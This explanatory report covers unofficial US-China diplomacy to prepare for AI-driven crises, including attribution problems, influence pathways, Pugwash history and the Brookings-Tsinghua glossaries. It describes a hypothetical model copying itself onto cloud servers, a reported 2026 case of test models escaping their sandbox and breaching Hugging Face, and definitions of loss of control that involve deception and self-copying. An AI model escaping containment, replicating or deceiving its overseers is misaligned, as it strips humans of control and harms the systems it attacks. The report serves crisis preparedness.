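# Preparing for AI-driven crises through unofficial diplomacy between major powers

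## What Track II diplomacy is and what makes an AI crisis different

A government that finds an AI system breaking into its hospitals or power grid may be unable to tell whether it faces an accident or an attack by a rival state. Track II diplomacy is one way to prepare for such a crisis. It consists of unofficial meetings between former officials, scholars, scientists and company staff from different countries, who often know their governments' thinking but cannot make commitments on their behalf. In recent years, a number of these meetings, many of them between Americans and Chinese, have discussed advanced AI and what states should do when it goes badly wrong.

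### Three tracks of diplomacy

In Track 1, or official, diplomacy, presidents, ministers and diplomats speak for their governments and can reach agreements that bind those governments. Track 1.5 meetings bring together outside experts and serving officials, who usually attend in a private capacity. Track II meetings include no serving officials. The US Institute of Peace (USIP) notes in its guide to these terms that neither unofficial format carries the weight of a meeting between governments. An official at a Track 1.5 meeting can suggest an idea that their ministry has not approved, but nobody there can promise that a warship will turn back or that a data centre will shut down.

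The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that runs both Track 1.5 and Track II dialogues, gives an example of each. From 2004 to 2019, a Track 1.5 series on nuclear weapons brought American and Chinese think-tank experts and retired officials together with serving government and military officials. The 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization grew out of Track II contacts that became Track 1 negotiations.

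People held such meetings long before Davidson and Montville (1981) named them in *Foreign Policy According to Freud*, with Cold War talks between Americans and Russians in mind. Their definition optimistically assumed that people on opposite sides of a conflict would respond to good will and reasonableness. Montville's *Track Two Diplomacy* (2006) also quoted a fuller definition from 1987, in which unofficial talks help leaders by exploring possible solutions out of public view and are "in no way a substitute" for official relations. Talks about AI crises fit the 1987 definition better because they aim to find procedures that two governments could use even while they distrust each other.

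The line between Track 1.5 and Track II is less sharp than the names imply. According to the book *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, participants range from people with no connection to government, through private citizens very close to their governments, to officials acting privately. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* reports that, according to organisers, both sides expect participants to brief their own officials afterwards, even when no official has attended. (Founders Pledge is a charity that advises donors and has supported several US-China dialogues.) A meeting of private citizens can therefore work much like Track 1.5. Attendance is still the safer basis for the label, because outsiders can sometimes check who attended but can rarely check who reported to whom.

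### From incident to crisis

An AI incident is an event in which the behaviour, failure or misuse of an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites OECD work which found that regulations and databases differ on whether near misses count and whether actual harm is necessary. A definition that includes near misses is more useful for crisis planning, because a near miss in one country may be the only warning another country gets.

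An AI-driven crisis is an AI incident that makes governments fear grave harm or conflict and forces them to decide quickly. Even a minor intrusion into the systems that control nuclear weapons could become a crisis within minutes, whereas a failure that does great damage may not become one if everyone understands it.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, that a crisis shortens the time for decisions and weakens those who would normally block action. They think this could create an opening for cooperation if governments have prepared. Without preparation, the same pressure could just as easily lead to hasty retaliation. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) argues for acting earlier, by building institutions that can detect, investigate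 and learn from incidents before they cascade into society-wide crises.

### The five stages of crisis management

Computer-security teams have long divided their response to an incident into phases. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) draw on these phases in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* to list what a government must be able to do in an AI crisis. One of their examples is a loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' control and they cannot readily stop it. In this example, an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud servers. When other states are involved, the response to such an event has five stages.

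1. Preparation covers whatever governments settle beforehand, such as which agency would take charge, what the law would let it do and whom it would call abroad.
2. Detection begins when somebody notices the copy running, and includes working out that an AI system is involved at all.
3. Notification has two steps. The developer tells its own government, and that government decides whether to tell others.
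4. Containment means stopping the system and limiting the damage, for instance by having the cloud provider shut down the servers, which may stand in another country.
5. Review establishes what happened and changes the arrangements for next time.

Real events do not follow this order. Containment often starts before anyone understands the cause, and a government may have to notify a rival while its own engineers are still looking for the fault. Notification should still be a separate stage, because telling a rival about a dangerous failure is a political decision as well as a technical one.

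Unofficial talks are mostly a way to prepare for a crisis, and some evidence suggests that much of the later response depends on preparation. Mengesha and colleagues ran a small pilot in which they rated government capabilities against a set of severe AI scenarios. In the vast majority of cases, they judged that a government could not use the capability in time unless it had prepared it in advance. Joint action with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule for setting priorities. The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities and did the rating itself, so these results are preliminary.

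Some states have begun to prepare at home. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, and that the country's national guidelines set out severity levels and a four-phase response. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that the responsible Chinese standards committee issued an emergency-response guide for generative AI services in September 2025. A domestic plan of this kind can guide officials' response inside the country, but it doesn't settle what they would tell Washington or whether Washington would believe them.

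### Why AI crises are hard to manage between states

Governments have decades of practice with nuclear alerts and collisions at sea. That experience is only a partial guide to an AI crisis because attribution is unclear, AI systems act at machine speed, private companies hold the key facts, and capabilities are kept secret.

Attribution means working out who or what caused an event, and whether it was deliberate. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) referred to an "attacker" and suggested two possible sources, a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or a freely downloadable one with no restrictions. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI said five days later that the source was instead models it was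 testing, which had escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to hold them. By then Hugging Face had gone to the police, but its chief executive now said the company believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If the two companies had been rival states, the victim might have spent those five days preparing to retaliate.

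Intent is usually the harder part to establish. Gomez and colleagues left it out of their criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, partly because responders can rarely determine it when they first assess an event. The source of a nuclear or naval incident is easier to identify. Radar and satellites can trace a land-based ballistic missile back to its launch site, and a warship that rams another can usually be identified by its flag and crew, though governments may argue for years about what its captain intended.

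The speed of AI systems makes the attribution problem worse. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events in the intruder's log, from a campaign that spread through several of its internal systems over a weekend. It used AI tools to reconstruct the events in hours rather than the usual days, but only after the commercial models it tried first had blocked the work, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Nuclear planners also have little time, since an intercontinental missile reaches its target in about half an hour, but in a missile launch leaders face a small number of large events for which they have rehearsed procedures. A collision between warships is over quickly, and officials usually have hours or days to talk afterward. An AI system can take thousands of small steps across many networks before anybody reads the logs, and continue while officials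 are still working out whom to call.

AI crises also differ in who has the facts. Governments own warheads and warships, but Wilkinson and colleagues observe that private companies control most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. After the July breach, OpenAI (2026) reviewed the event itself, with outside advisers and under the oversight of its own safety committee. Gomez and colleagues describe a "detection asymmetry" in which, for most types of AI incident, developers are almost alone in seeing the danger early and have the least institutional incentive to report it. The Soviet state owned the Chernobyl reactor that exploded in 1986, and its neighbours complained that Moscow had been slow to share what it knew. In an AI crisis, a government might have nothing to share because the company has not told it.

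In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo concludes that Washington and Beijing would each need rules requiring companies to report serious incidents at home before they could reliably notify each other. This dependence on companies for information is also one reason to hold unofficial talks on this subject. Track II meetings can include a company's engineers, who have no obvious place in a negotiation between governments.

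Secrecy about AI capabilities makes it harder for a state to explain an incident honestly. To show that it was an accident, the state may have to reveal what the system can do, or that it exists. A navy explaining a collision also has secrets to protect, but its rivals usually know already that the ship exists. Satellites can photograph large data centres as well as missile silos and naval bases, but rivals can learn little from a photograph about the software running inside a data centre. Founders Pledge warns that states are especially prone to overestimate a rival in fields like this, where independent checks are difficult, and a state that overestimates its rival's AI is presumably more likely to take an accident for an attack. Inspection would help, but Wilkinson and colleagues judge that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights, the numerical values learned in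 training that largely determine a model's behaviour.

### Which powers are involved

The United States and China dominate the subject, mainly because they build the most capable AI systems. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* places the world's most powerful models in these two countries, with China slightly behind. Together they also outspend the rest of the world on AI, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, who put reported private AI investment in the United States at $110 billion and expected Chinese AI investment in 2025 at $98 billion. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

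Both countries also have nuclear weapons and are bringing AI into their armed forces. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes how each government wants the military advantages of AI but worries about how AI might affect decisions on nuclear use. In 2021, a Chinese position paper on military AI had already warned of strategic miscalculation and escalation. In May 2026, alarm in both capitals over Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic, led officials to explore reviving talks on an emergency channel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In September, the two governments agreed to set up such a channel.

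American officials have worried mainly about cyber vulnerabilities and loss of control, while the Chinese government has thought more about the stability of its regime and about making its own hardware, according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*. Chinese officials may therefore see a pretext for tighter export controls in an incident that American officials consider a shared safety problem.

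Russia and the European states are involved less often, and when they are, it is largely because of nuclear weapons. Some dialogues focus on the P5, the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. All five depend on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn nuclear forces of an attack and carry orders to them. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that if an AI incident involved such systems in the United States or China, news of it should quickly reach the leaders of both countries.

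## How unofficial talks influence governments

Participants in Track II meetings can't order government agencies to act, so they have to go home and persuade people who can. An idea can get lost at several points in this process, which Founders Pledge traced after interviewing organisers, participants and current and former policymakers. Its analysis describes how dialogues can influence governments but only partly tests whether they do.

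### From the meeting room to a decision

The influence of unofficial talks on governments begins with who is invited. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) guide for organisers, recommends inviting people who appreciate how hard the problem is, will look beyond official positions and have good connections to the groups the organisers hope to influence.

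Participants spend most of the early sessions learning what the other side thinks, and tend to do detailed work on shared problems later, once they know each other. They then report to their governments through written summaries, formal briefings or private conversations. Practitioners call this step "transfer", and Founders Pledge advises funders to check that a convener has planned for it. It quotes a former American official who took part in US-China talks on AI and biology as saying that former officials could simply "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues.

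In the last step, intelligence analysts compare what participants heard with other evidence, and policy staff decide whether to act on it. One office may adopt an idea that another ignores. A proposal on AI incidents might need support from a foreign ministry, a cyber agency and the armed forces, as well as from the companies that have most of the information about them.

Any of these steps can fail. The convener may invite people whom nobody in government listens to, or the delegates may only recite official positions. A briefing may reach a junior official who has no reason to pass it on, or a senior one who doesn't believe it. Even a sympathetic official may have to wait for a political opening, and may leave office before it comes.

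### Seven pathways to influence

Founders Pledge identifies seven ways a dialogue can affect policy. They overlap, and some are more useful than others for preparing for a crisis.

| Pathway | How it works | Use in crisis preparation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information exchange | Each side learns more about the other's capabilities and intentions | Direct: makes it less likely that a government mistakes an accident for an attack |
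| Problem-solving | Experts work out technical and legal details | Direct: can produce definitions and procedures in advance |
| Expert communities | Participants learn the subject and get to know their counterparts, and some later join governments | Direct: gives officials people who can help them interpret an incident |
| Support for Track 1 | Participants test ideas before officials commit to them | Direct, if governments are negotiating about crises |
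| Hedging against political change | Unofficial talks continue when official ones stop | Indirect: preserves earlier work |
| Raising an issue's salience | Experts alert busy officials to a neglected risk | Indirect: gives governments a reason to start preparing |
| Crisis backchannels | Participants pass on messages when official lines are silent | Direct: can work during the crisis itself |

Founders Pledge describes problem-solving as a "diplomatic subsidy", in which outside experts do work that officials lack the time, knowledge or political freedom to do. The best-known example comes from the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 and brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Negotiations on a nuclear test ban had stalled because the United States wanted inspectors on Soviet soil to tell earthquakes from secret tests, and the Soviet Union objected. According to British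 Pugwash (2025), American and Soviet scientists at a 1962 Pugwash meeting came up with the "black box", a sealed set of instruments that would monitor seismic activity remotely. President Kennedy's science adviser and the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission credited Pugwash with a breakthrough.

The two governments never used the boxes. The treaty they signed in 1963 banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where seismic monitoring would have mattered most. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* attributes this exception to American fears that the Soviets could muffle explosions in deep caverns, and Soviet fears about on-site inspections. The black box proposal helped restart deadlocked negotiations, but it didn't settle the hardest question, which was how to verify a ban on underground tests.

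Unofficial talks can also support Track 1 by letting officials float a "trial balloon". Officials ask a participant to raise an idea and see how the other side reacts. If the reaction is bad, neither government loses face. In one of the few attempts to measure the benefit of combining tracks, the political scientist Tobias Böhmelt estimated that official mediation of conflicts was about 1.2 times as effective when combined with unofficial talks. Founders Pledge considers this weak evidence, partly because parties who badly want a settlement may be more likely to use both kinds of talks.

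Unofficial talks are most valuable as a hedge in countries where elections regularly change the government. If a new president ends official talks, a Track II group can continue and even recruit the officials who have just lost their jobs. Contacts from unofficial meetings may also become useful years later. Henry Kissinger, who attended several Pugwash meetings in the 1960s, learned in Prague in 1967 that the Soviets were worried about a rapprochement between the United States and China. Two years later he was national security adviser and could pursue one. Founders Pledge doubts that Pugwash was decisive, since any competent adviser might have seen the opportunity.

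The Founders Pledge analysis argues that raising an issue's salience is the strongest of the seven ways talks can influence governments. One session of talks usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000 and can reach influential people in several countries, including China, where foreign donors cannot easily pay for policy advocacy. Talks can also prompt a government's experts to start their own research to avoid embarrassment, for example if the other delegation keeps arriving with long research reports on AI misuse.

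In the summer of 2020, parts of the Chinese military apparently believed that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former US defence official told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials first raised this fear through Track II and Track 1.5 dialogues with American institutions. The message reached the leaders of the Defense Department, who used an official telephone link to reassure their Chinese counterparts. If this account is right, Washington learned through unofficial contacts that a call was necessary, but the call still had to come from someone with authority. The claim about the dialogues rests on one anonymous interview.

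### How information can help without trust

Information exchange is meant to weaken the security dilemma, in which a state that feels insecure strengthens its forces. Its rival cannot tell whether the new forces are for defence, assumes the worst and strengthens its own, which seems to confirm the first state's fear. Both states end up less secure, even if neither intended to attack.

The same AI research can serve both safety and power, so a government may fund it as a precaution while its rival sees an attempt to get ahead. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, can make the model safer but also makes it more useful.

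A dialogue can reduce the uncertainty behind the spiral even if the participants distrust each other. Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a Chinese laboratory is secretly building AI for cyberattacks. A Chinese delegate's denial is weak evidence, because the delegate would probably deny it either way. But suppose the laboratory sends its senior safety researchers, and the rest of the delegation defers to them. If the analyst thinks this is twice as likely when a laboratory has no secret programme, the analyst should lower the estimate to about 33%, whether or not the delegate is honest.

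Founders Pledge lists clues of this kind, such as who attends, who speaks first, where people sit and how they react to a proposal. Analysts can check them against satellite images, chip purchases and reports from other dialogues. The clues can also make a government more suspicious, which is useful if the rival really is hostile. Assurances need the same checking. Reuters, cited by Founders Pledge, reported that Chinese delegates at one unofficial nuclear dialogue said their country would not resort to nuclear threats over Taiwan. American officials could hardly rely on this assurance alone, but they could compare it with what China's forces were doing.

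The Soviet biological weapons programme involved a misreading that persisted for years. Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the United States announced the end of its offensive programme in November 1969 and then destroyed its stockpiles. In 1972 both countries signed a convention banning such weapons. The Soviet Union was then embarking on a massive expansion of its programme, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Alibek, who defected from the programme, writes in his memoir *Biohazard* that it grew over the next two decades into the largest in the world. Founders Pledge quotes him as saying that the Soviets had no doubt that American offensive work continued, even if their spies could find no evidence of it.

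Founders Pledge suggests that more contact between experts might have prevented this. That is possible, but the Soviet programme was not simply the result of an honest mistake. It dated from the 1920s, so fear of American cheating can at most explain its growth after 1969. The United States also caused some of that fear. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that, according to two historians of the programme, US intelligence had spread false stories about secret American weapons work, which may have led the Soviets to expand their production of anthrax. The Soviets spread false stories too. Leitenberg's testimony to Congress, also called *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), describes how they fabricated accusations of American germ warfare for decades, starting in 1949. Scientists from the two countries met at Pugwash throughout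 the 1970s, but this evidently wasn't enough to correct the misreading.

### What the Pugwash conferences achieved

The strongest case for Pugwash's influence concerns the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territories against nuclear missiles. By the early 1960s, some American scientists had concluded that such defences were dangerous. A rival could respond by building enough warheads to overwhelm them, which would speed up the arms race. In a crisis, each side would also have a reason to strike first, because its defences would then face only a weakened retaliation.

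Many Soviet scientists at first disagreed with the case against missile defences. At a Pugwash conference in India in 1964, the physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov argued that the Soviet Union should have them. That year, according to the physicist Frank von Hippel, American scientists also argued against missile defences in conversations with senior Soviet colleagues and proposed a treaty. By 1972 Millionshchikov was listing the ABM Treaty among the agreements that had resulted from Pugwash proposals. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) quotes this assessment from a Soviet archive. It is evidence of how Soviet participants saw their role, though Millionshchikov had an interest in crediting Pugwash. His list also includes the convention on biological weapons, which the Soviet government was already violating.

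Martin (2022), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, checked each link in this story, relying largely on Evangelista's earlier research. There is strong evidence that the scientists came to trust each other and that the talks changed minds. For example, the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. However, the Americans brought the idea of limiting missile defences to Pugwash rather than developing it there.

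It is harder to show that the Soviet scientists then changed their government's policy. They had good connections to the leadership, and political leaders took notice when a Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official disagreed about missile defence at a 1967 conference. But there is almost no record of scientists making their case to the leaders directly. Soviet leaders may have given up missile defences simply because they had decided that the technology wouldn't work. Martin considers it about equally likely that the scientists' argument was crucial. In either case, the leaders already wanted an arms control agreement, so they were at least partly receptive to what the scientists were proposing.

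A commenter on Martin's study objected that it had picked one of the most successful dialogues, which could bias the conclusion. Martin replied that the aim was to learn how much a dialogue can achieve at its best. That aim is reasonable, but it makes the case weak evidence about the average dialogue. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, adds that Pugwash's influence is hard to research because its conferences are private and its organisation is complex.

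Evangelista's work also shows that Pugwash influenced debates within the Soviet government. As Founders Pledge recounts, the Soviet state kept military data so secret that moderates in Moscow depended on foreign contacts even for basic figures comparing the two sides' forces. When Mikhail Gorbachev allowed a more open debate in the 1980s, the reformers kept drawing on their Western colleagues for facts and ideas, which helped them win. An AI dialogue might similarly help officials who favour caution but know little about what their own country's companies or armed forces are building.

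Evangelista's *The paradox of state strength* (1995) finds that a closed, centralised state can be easier to influence than a more open one. Foreign scientists and their Soviet allies had considerable success on nuclear testing and missile defence in the 1980s, when an idea could prevail against strong opposition if the general secretary supported it. After 1989 they could campaign more freely but had less effect on policy.

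Founders Pledge thinks something similar might be true in China, where Xi Jinping has concentrated power. Evangelista is more doubtful. Soviet leaders respected scientists and gave them privileged access, but it is unclear whether China's leaders do the same. Meetings between Soviet and American scientists were also rare enough to be special, whereas Chinese and American experts have many other contacts.

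### Why the same people need to keep meeting

Almost every organiser and participant who spoke to Founders Pledge stressed the importance of meeting in person. Chinese delegates often read out prepared statements in the formal sessions and speak more candidly over coffee, dinner or drinks. Video calls don't allow for such conversations, and they are easier to eavesdrop on. Founders Pledge therefore defends spending on good hotels and business-class flights, which can attract senior people and give them time to talk.

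Repeated contact also matters, because people usually reject an unwelcome argument the first time they hear it but may take it more seriously the third time if it comes from someone they have learned to trust. Martin concludes that informal meetings outside the main Pugwash conferences were crucial in winning over Soviet scientists, and that these meetings happened only because the conferences had already created personal ties. Guest and colleagues point out that inviting new people creates more relationships than inviting the same people every time, though weaker ones, and they leave the balance to the organisers. Continuity matters more than usual in crisis preparation, because a backchannel needs two people who already know each other well enough to believe what they hear.

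Some supporters of Track II cite research on "intergroup contact", the idea that people become less prejudiced against a group when they spend time with its members. Much of this research began with racial prejudice, including studies of black and white students who shared a dormitory. A 2006 meta-analysis found that more contact went with less prejudice, with a mean correlation of about -0.215. The effect is real but modest, since contact accounted for less than 5% of the variation in prejudice. It tended to be larger in studies with better measurements, which strengthens the evidence for it.

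Still, Founders Pledge is right not to rely on this research. The United States and China have conflicting interests over Taiwan and technology, which would remain even if every official on both sides lost their prejudices. It is also unclear how a change in attitude among thirty delegates would spread to a government. Martin finds that the trust between scientists at Pugwash probably did not lead to greater trust between officials.

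### Risks and how organisers limit them

Dialogues can also do harm, and much of the practical advice on avoiding this comes from the two IAPS guides, published in October 2023 and May 2024. Both predate the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, so their advice on what is safe to discuss may need updating.

Unofficial talks, like any channel that carries information, can spread disinformation. A delegate who exaggerates their country's AI capabilities could push the other side to speed up its own AI development. Founders Pledge recommends that organisers ask for evidence for specific claims, debrief their own participants afterwards about what to believe, and tell officials which claims nobody could support. Comparing notes across dialogues would expose coordinated falsehoods, but organisers currently do little of this.

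Intelligence services also take an interest in these talks. One interviewee told Founders Pledge that some dialogues were "stacked with collectors" from China's Ministry of State Security and other agencies. Organisers cannot prevent this, so they warn participants to assume that everything they say will reach the other government. This may even help when a delegation wants to send a message. An American participant in the talks on AI and biology was happy for Chinese intelligence officers to write reports, because the message would reach Beijing faster. But an engineer whose laptop holds company secrets is still at risk, and the IAPS advice on sensitive topics explicitly does not cover espionage.

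Leaks of useful technical knowledge are a particular problem in talks about AI. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) distinguish between revealing how to build a more capable system and revealing how capable a country's systems already are. A delegation can reveal its country's capabilities by accident. If it keeps returning to AI-designed bioweapons, the other side may conclude that laboratories in that country have found something alarming. Guest and Williams suggest safer subjects, such as comparing national regulations, agreeing on "red lines" that no developer should cross, and studying how AI systems from different makers interact. Guest and colleagues also advise organisers to ban technical specifics and choose people who will respect the ban. They think the danger is easy to overstate, since researchers who want to share an insight can already publish it.

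These precautions have drawbacks, as both guides acknowledge. Talks would often be more productive if participants could describe what they had seen in unreleased models. This limitation is serious for crisis preparation, because a government needs to know what AI accidents look like in order to recognise a rival's. Guest and colleagues also suggest spending little time on military uses of AI, which encourage participants to think competitively. That advice was sensible for scientists discussing how to keep AI under control, but people preparing for a crisis between nuclear powers can't follow it, because the armed forces would be involved from the start.

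Participants often give scripted positions when their government controls who may attend. In communist Czechoslovakia, Soviet and party control ruled out independent participation in Pugwash, according to a review published by H-Diplo. Organisers can make it safer to speak candidly by using the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. They can also split a deadlocked meeting into small working groups. Skilled facilitators also help. One experienced facilitator, Peter Jones, broke a deadlock between two delegations by pointing out that each thought of its own country's politics as messy and the other's as orderly, so each was waiting for the other to move first.

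The last risk is that participants have no access to decision-makers. Founders Pledge advises against funding dialogues with no link to policymaking, and Martin's study supports this, since Pugwash worked mainly through the Soviet scientists' connections. The 2023 IAPS guide, however, is mostly about dialogues among technical experts, who may lack such connections. A meeting on AI crises probably needs both engineers who understand the systems and former officials who still have access to ministers.

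Participants can also lose access to officials by attending. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom critics considered too friendly to communism. President Johnson's administration kept its distance for fear of political attacks. To avoid this, Guest and colleagues recommend non-partisan funding, delegates with a range of views about the other country, and some participants from third countries. Founders Pledge adds that organisers should keep their governments informed and make clear that nobody is negotiating on their behalf. This is also a legal precaution in the United States, where the Logan Act of 1799 makes some unauthorised diplomacy a crime. Delegates should also tell each other how little they control. Otherwise, when a company or ministry does the opposite of what its delegate seemed to favour, the other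 side may conclude that the delegate was lying.

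## The unofficial US-China dialogues on AI

Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. They have published glossaries, papers and some participants' names, so outsiders can learn more about it than about the other US-China dialogues on the subject.

### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

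In 2018, talk of an AI arms race was growing in Washington and Beijing, partly because the program AlphaGo had beaten the best human players of the board game Go. Chris Meserole, then at Brookings, worried that each government would build up its military AI without knowing what the other intended. He recalled the dialogue's origins in *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a Brookings webinar with members of both teams. The organisers chose a bilateral format because nuclear norms had started between two superpowers and spread from there. Brookings approached CISS after a session on AI at a Tsinghua conference in July 2019, and the first round followed in October.

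The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have paid for the meetings, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The teams meet in neutral countries, though they met online during the pandemic. They had completed 14 rounds by June 2026, about two a year, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the US Defense Department under President Biden, has led the American team in recent years. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, has taken part since the beginning.

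The agenda has moved from weapons towards AI systems that nobody can control. Early rounds dealt with how military AI identifies targets and whether it complies with international law. More than 30 members met in Dubai in November 2025. They discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and played through two scenarios, one about non-state actors and one about AI systems that behave inconsistently, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). More than 40 met in Munich three months later, and Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI"* (2026) lists loss of control, nuclear and biological security, and misuse by non-state actors among the topics.

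The teams published nothing for the first few years, which Meserole thinks helped people speak freely. Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos for the other, and Meserole thinks the most useful ones were about how AI systems fail. Some people in each country were arguing that their own side had to hurry because the rival didn't understand these failures and would rush unsafe systems into service. A memo showing that the other team knew about the same dangers weakened that argument. This is an organiser's own assessment, and an army can know about a danger and still not slow down.

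Xiao told the Brookings audience that the dialogue had met its original aims of opening a channel and building trust among the experts, but that tension between the governments had limited its progress. New sanctions sometimes made the talks harder. Ryan Hass, a former White House official on the American team, describes uneven progress in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), an interview with fellow member R. David Edelman. Some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, and then progress would come suddenly. A donor who judged the dialogue by a single meeting could easily get the wrong impression.

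### Why the teams began with definitions

By 2023 almost everyone in the field agreed that governments should manage the risks of AI. Dong Ting, a CISS researcher who joined the dialogue that year, recalled that experts kept running into the more basic question of what risks they were talking about. The teams had already found that they used the same words differently. They also had a precedent in the glossary of nuclear terms that the P5 had published in 2022 after ten years of difficult work.

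The teams wrote two parallel glossaries without seeking wording that both could accept, although Andrew Forrest, Minderoo's founder, has called the result a "common glossary". At the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, they compared the definitions that their own governments' agencies had published for six terms, including autonomous weapons and human-machine interaction. The first glossaries came out later that year as Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) and Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). In February 2025 the teams proposed 20 more terms, all about risk, and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The Chinese team published its definition of loss of control in December 2025, in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial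 Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025).

| Term | American experts | Chinese experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous weapon | A weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator | "Unacceptable" systems are lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop once activated, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways humans cannot predict. "Acceptable" ones always remain under human control |
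| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed, conscious decisions, know enough to act lawfully, and have proper training and a well-tested weapon | Not an official military term. Humans confirm critical steps, such as verifying the target and launching the strike |
| Loss of control | Humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them or copies itself | An AI system does not work towards the goals humans intended, or humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |

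These differences could matter in a negotiation. Under the American definition, a drone that picks its own targets is autonomous even if an operator can call it back. It would probably not be "unacceptable" under the Chinese criteria, because someone can still stop it. If the two governments agreed to ban autonomous weapons without agreeing on a definition, each could keep weapons that the other thought it had given up.

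The difference between the two sides' definitions of loss of control is more dangerous in a crisis. A faulty system that its operators can still switch off might count under the Chinese definition but not under the American one. Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote the Chinese entry, also includes cases where extremists learn from an AI model how to make nuclear or biological weapons, which Americans would normally call misuse. If Beijing told Washington about a "loss of control", American officials might prepare for a system spreading across the internet when the problem was a chatbot that had helped a terrorist.

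Li found no established definition of the term in Chinese writing on AI, so built one from dictionaries, a Chinese safety framework and international law. For the legal part, Li borrows two tests for whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it supports the group and also helps to organise or plan its military actions, and "effective control" if it ordered the particular act. Li suggests applying these tests to AI systems, which would distinguish an operator who runs a system in general from one who told it to do a specific thing. A government trying to explain an accident would want to make that distinction.

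The American team has also defined an "out of control AI-powered military crisis". In one version, a technical failure sets off a chain reaction that governments cannot quickly stop. In the other, every machine might be working properly, but governments have little confidence that they can tell which of their own actions will escalate the conflict, or whether the other side's escalation is deliberate.

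Dong values the exercise mostly because it shows where the two countries perceive risks differently and why. But Brookings notes that the exercise's definitions are unofficial and that government policy will supersede them. The definitions will help officials on duty in an emergency only if their own agencies have adopted or at least taught them.

### What the members have written about crises

Members of both teams have also published papers together in which one member proposes an idea and the others reply. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases. In the first, initiation, a system fails or a government uses it provocatively. In the second, action, the system does something that other states can observe. The third, effect, is the result of that action, such as deaths or damaged infrastructure. In the fourth, response,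 the harmed state limits the damage, fights back or retaliates. If it uses AI to respond, a new failure can start the sequence again.

Other states see only the action, so they may be unable to tell whether it was ordered or caused by a malfunction. Sisson therefore asks which causes the two countries should try to control first. The usual way to rank risks is to multiply the probability of an event by its seriousness, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities. Governments could instead count the scenarios in which a type of system might cause a crisis, or start with the systems closest to deployment. Sun Chenghao of CISS prefers the second approach, while watching for less mature technologies that might arrive suddenly.

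In reply, Kahl explains why even an agreed ranking would be hard to turn into arms control. The software for a cyberattack may sit on civilian or military networks, and a drone that runs on AI looks much like one that doesn't. Inspectors would need so much access that each side would fear espionage. Kahl therefore suggests steps that need less checking, including a shared list of failure types, advance notice of exercises with drone swarms, and ways to confirm that a message on an official channel is not an AI-generated fake. A government could start on some of these modest measures without much trust in the other side.

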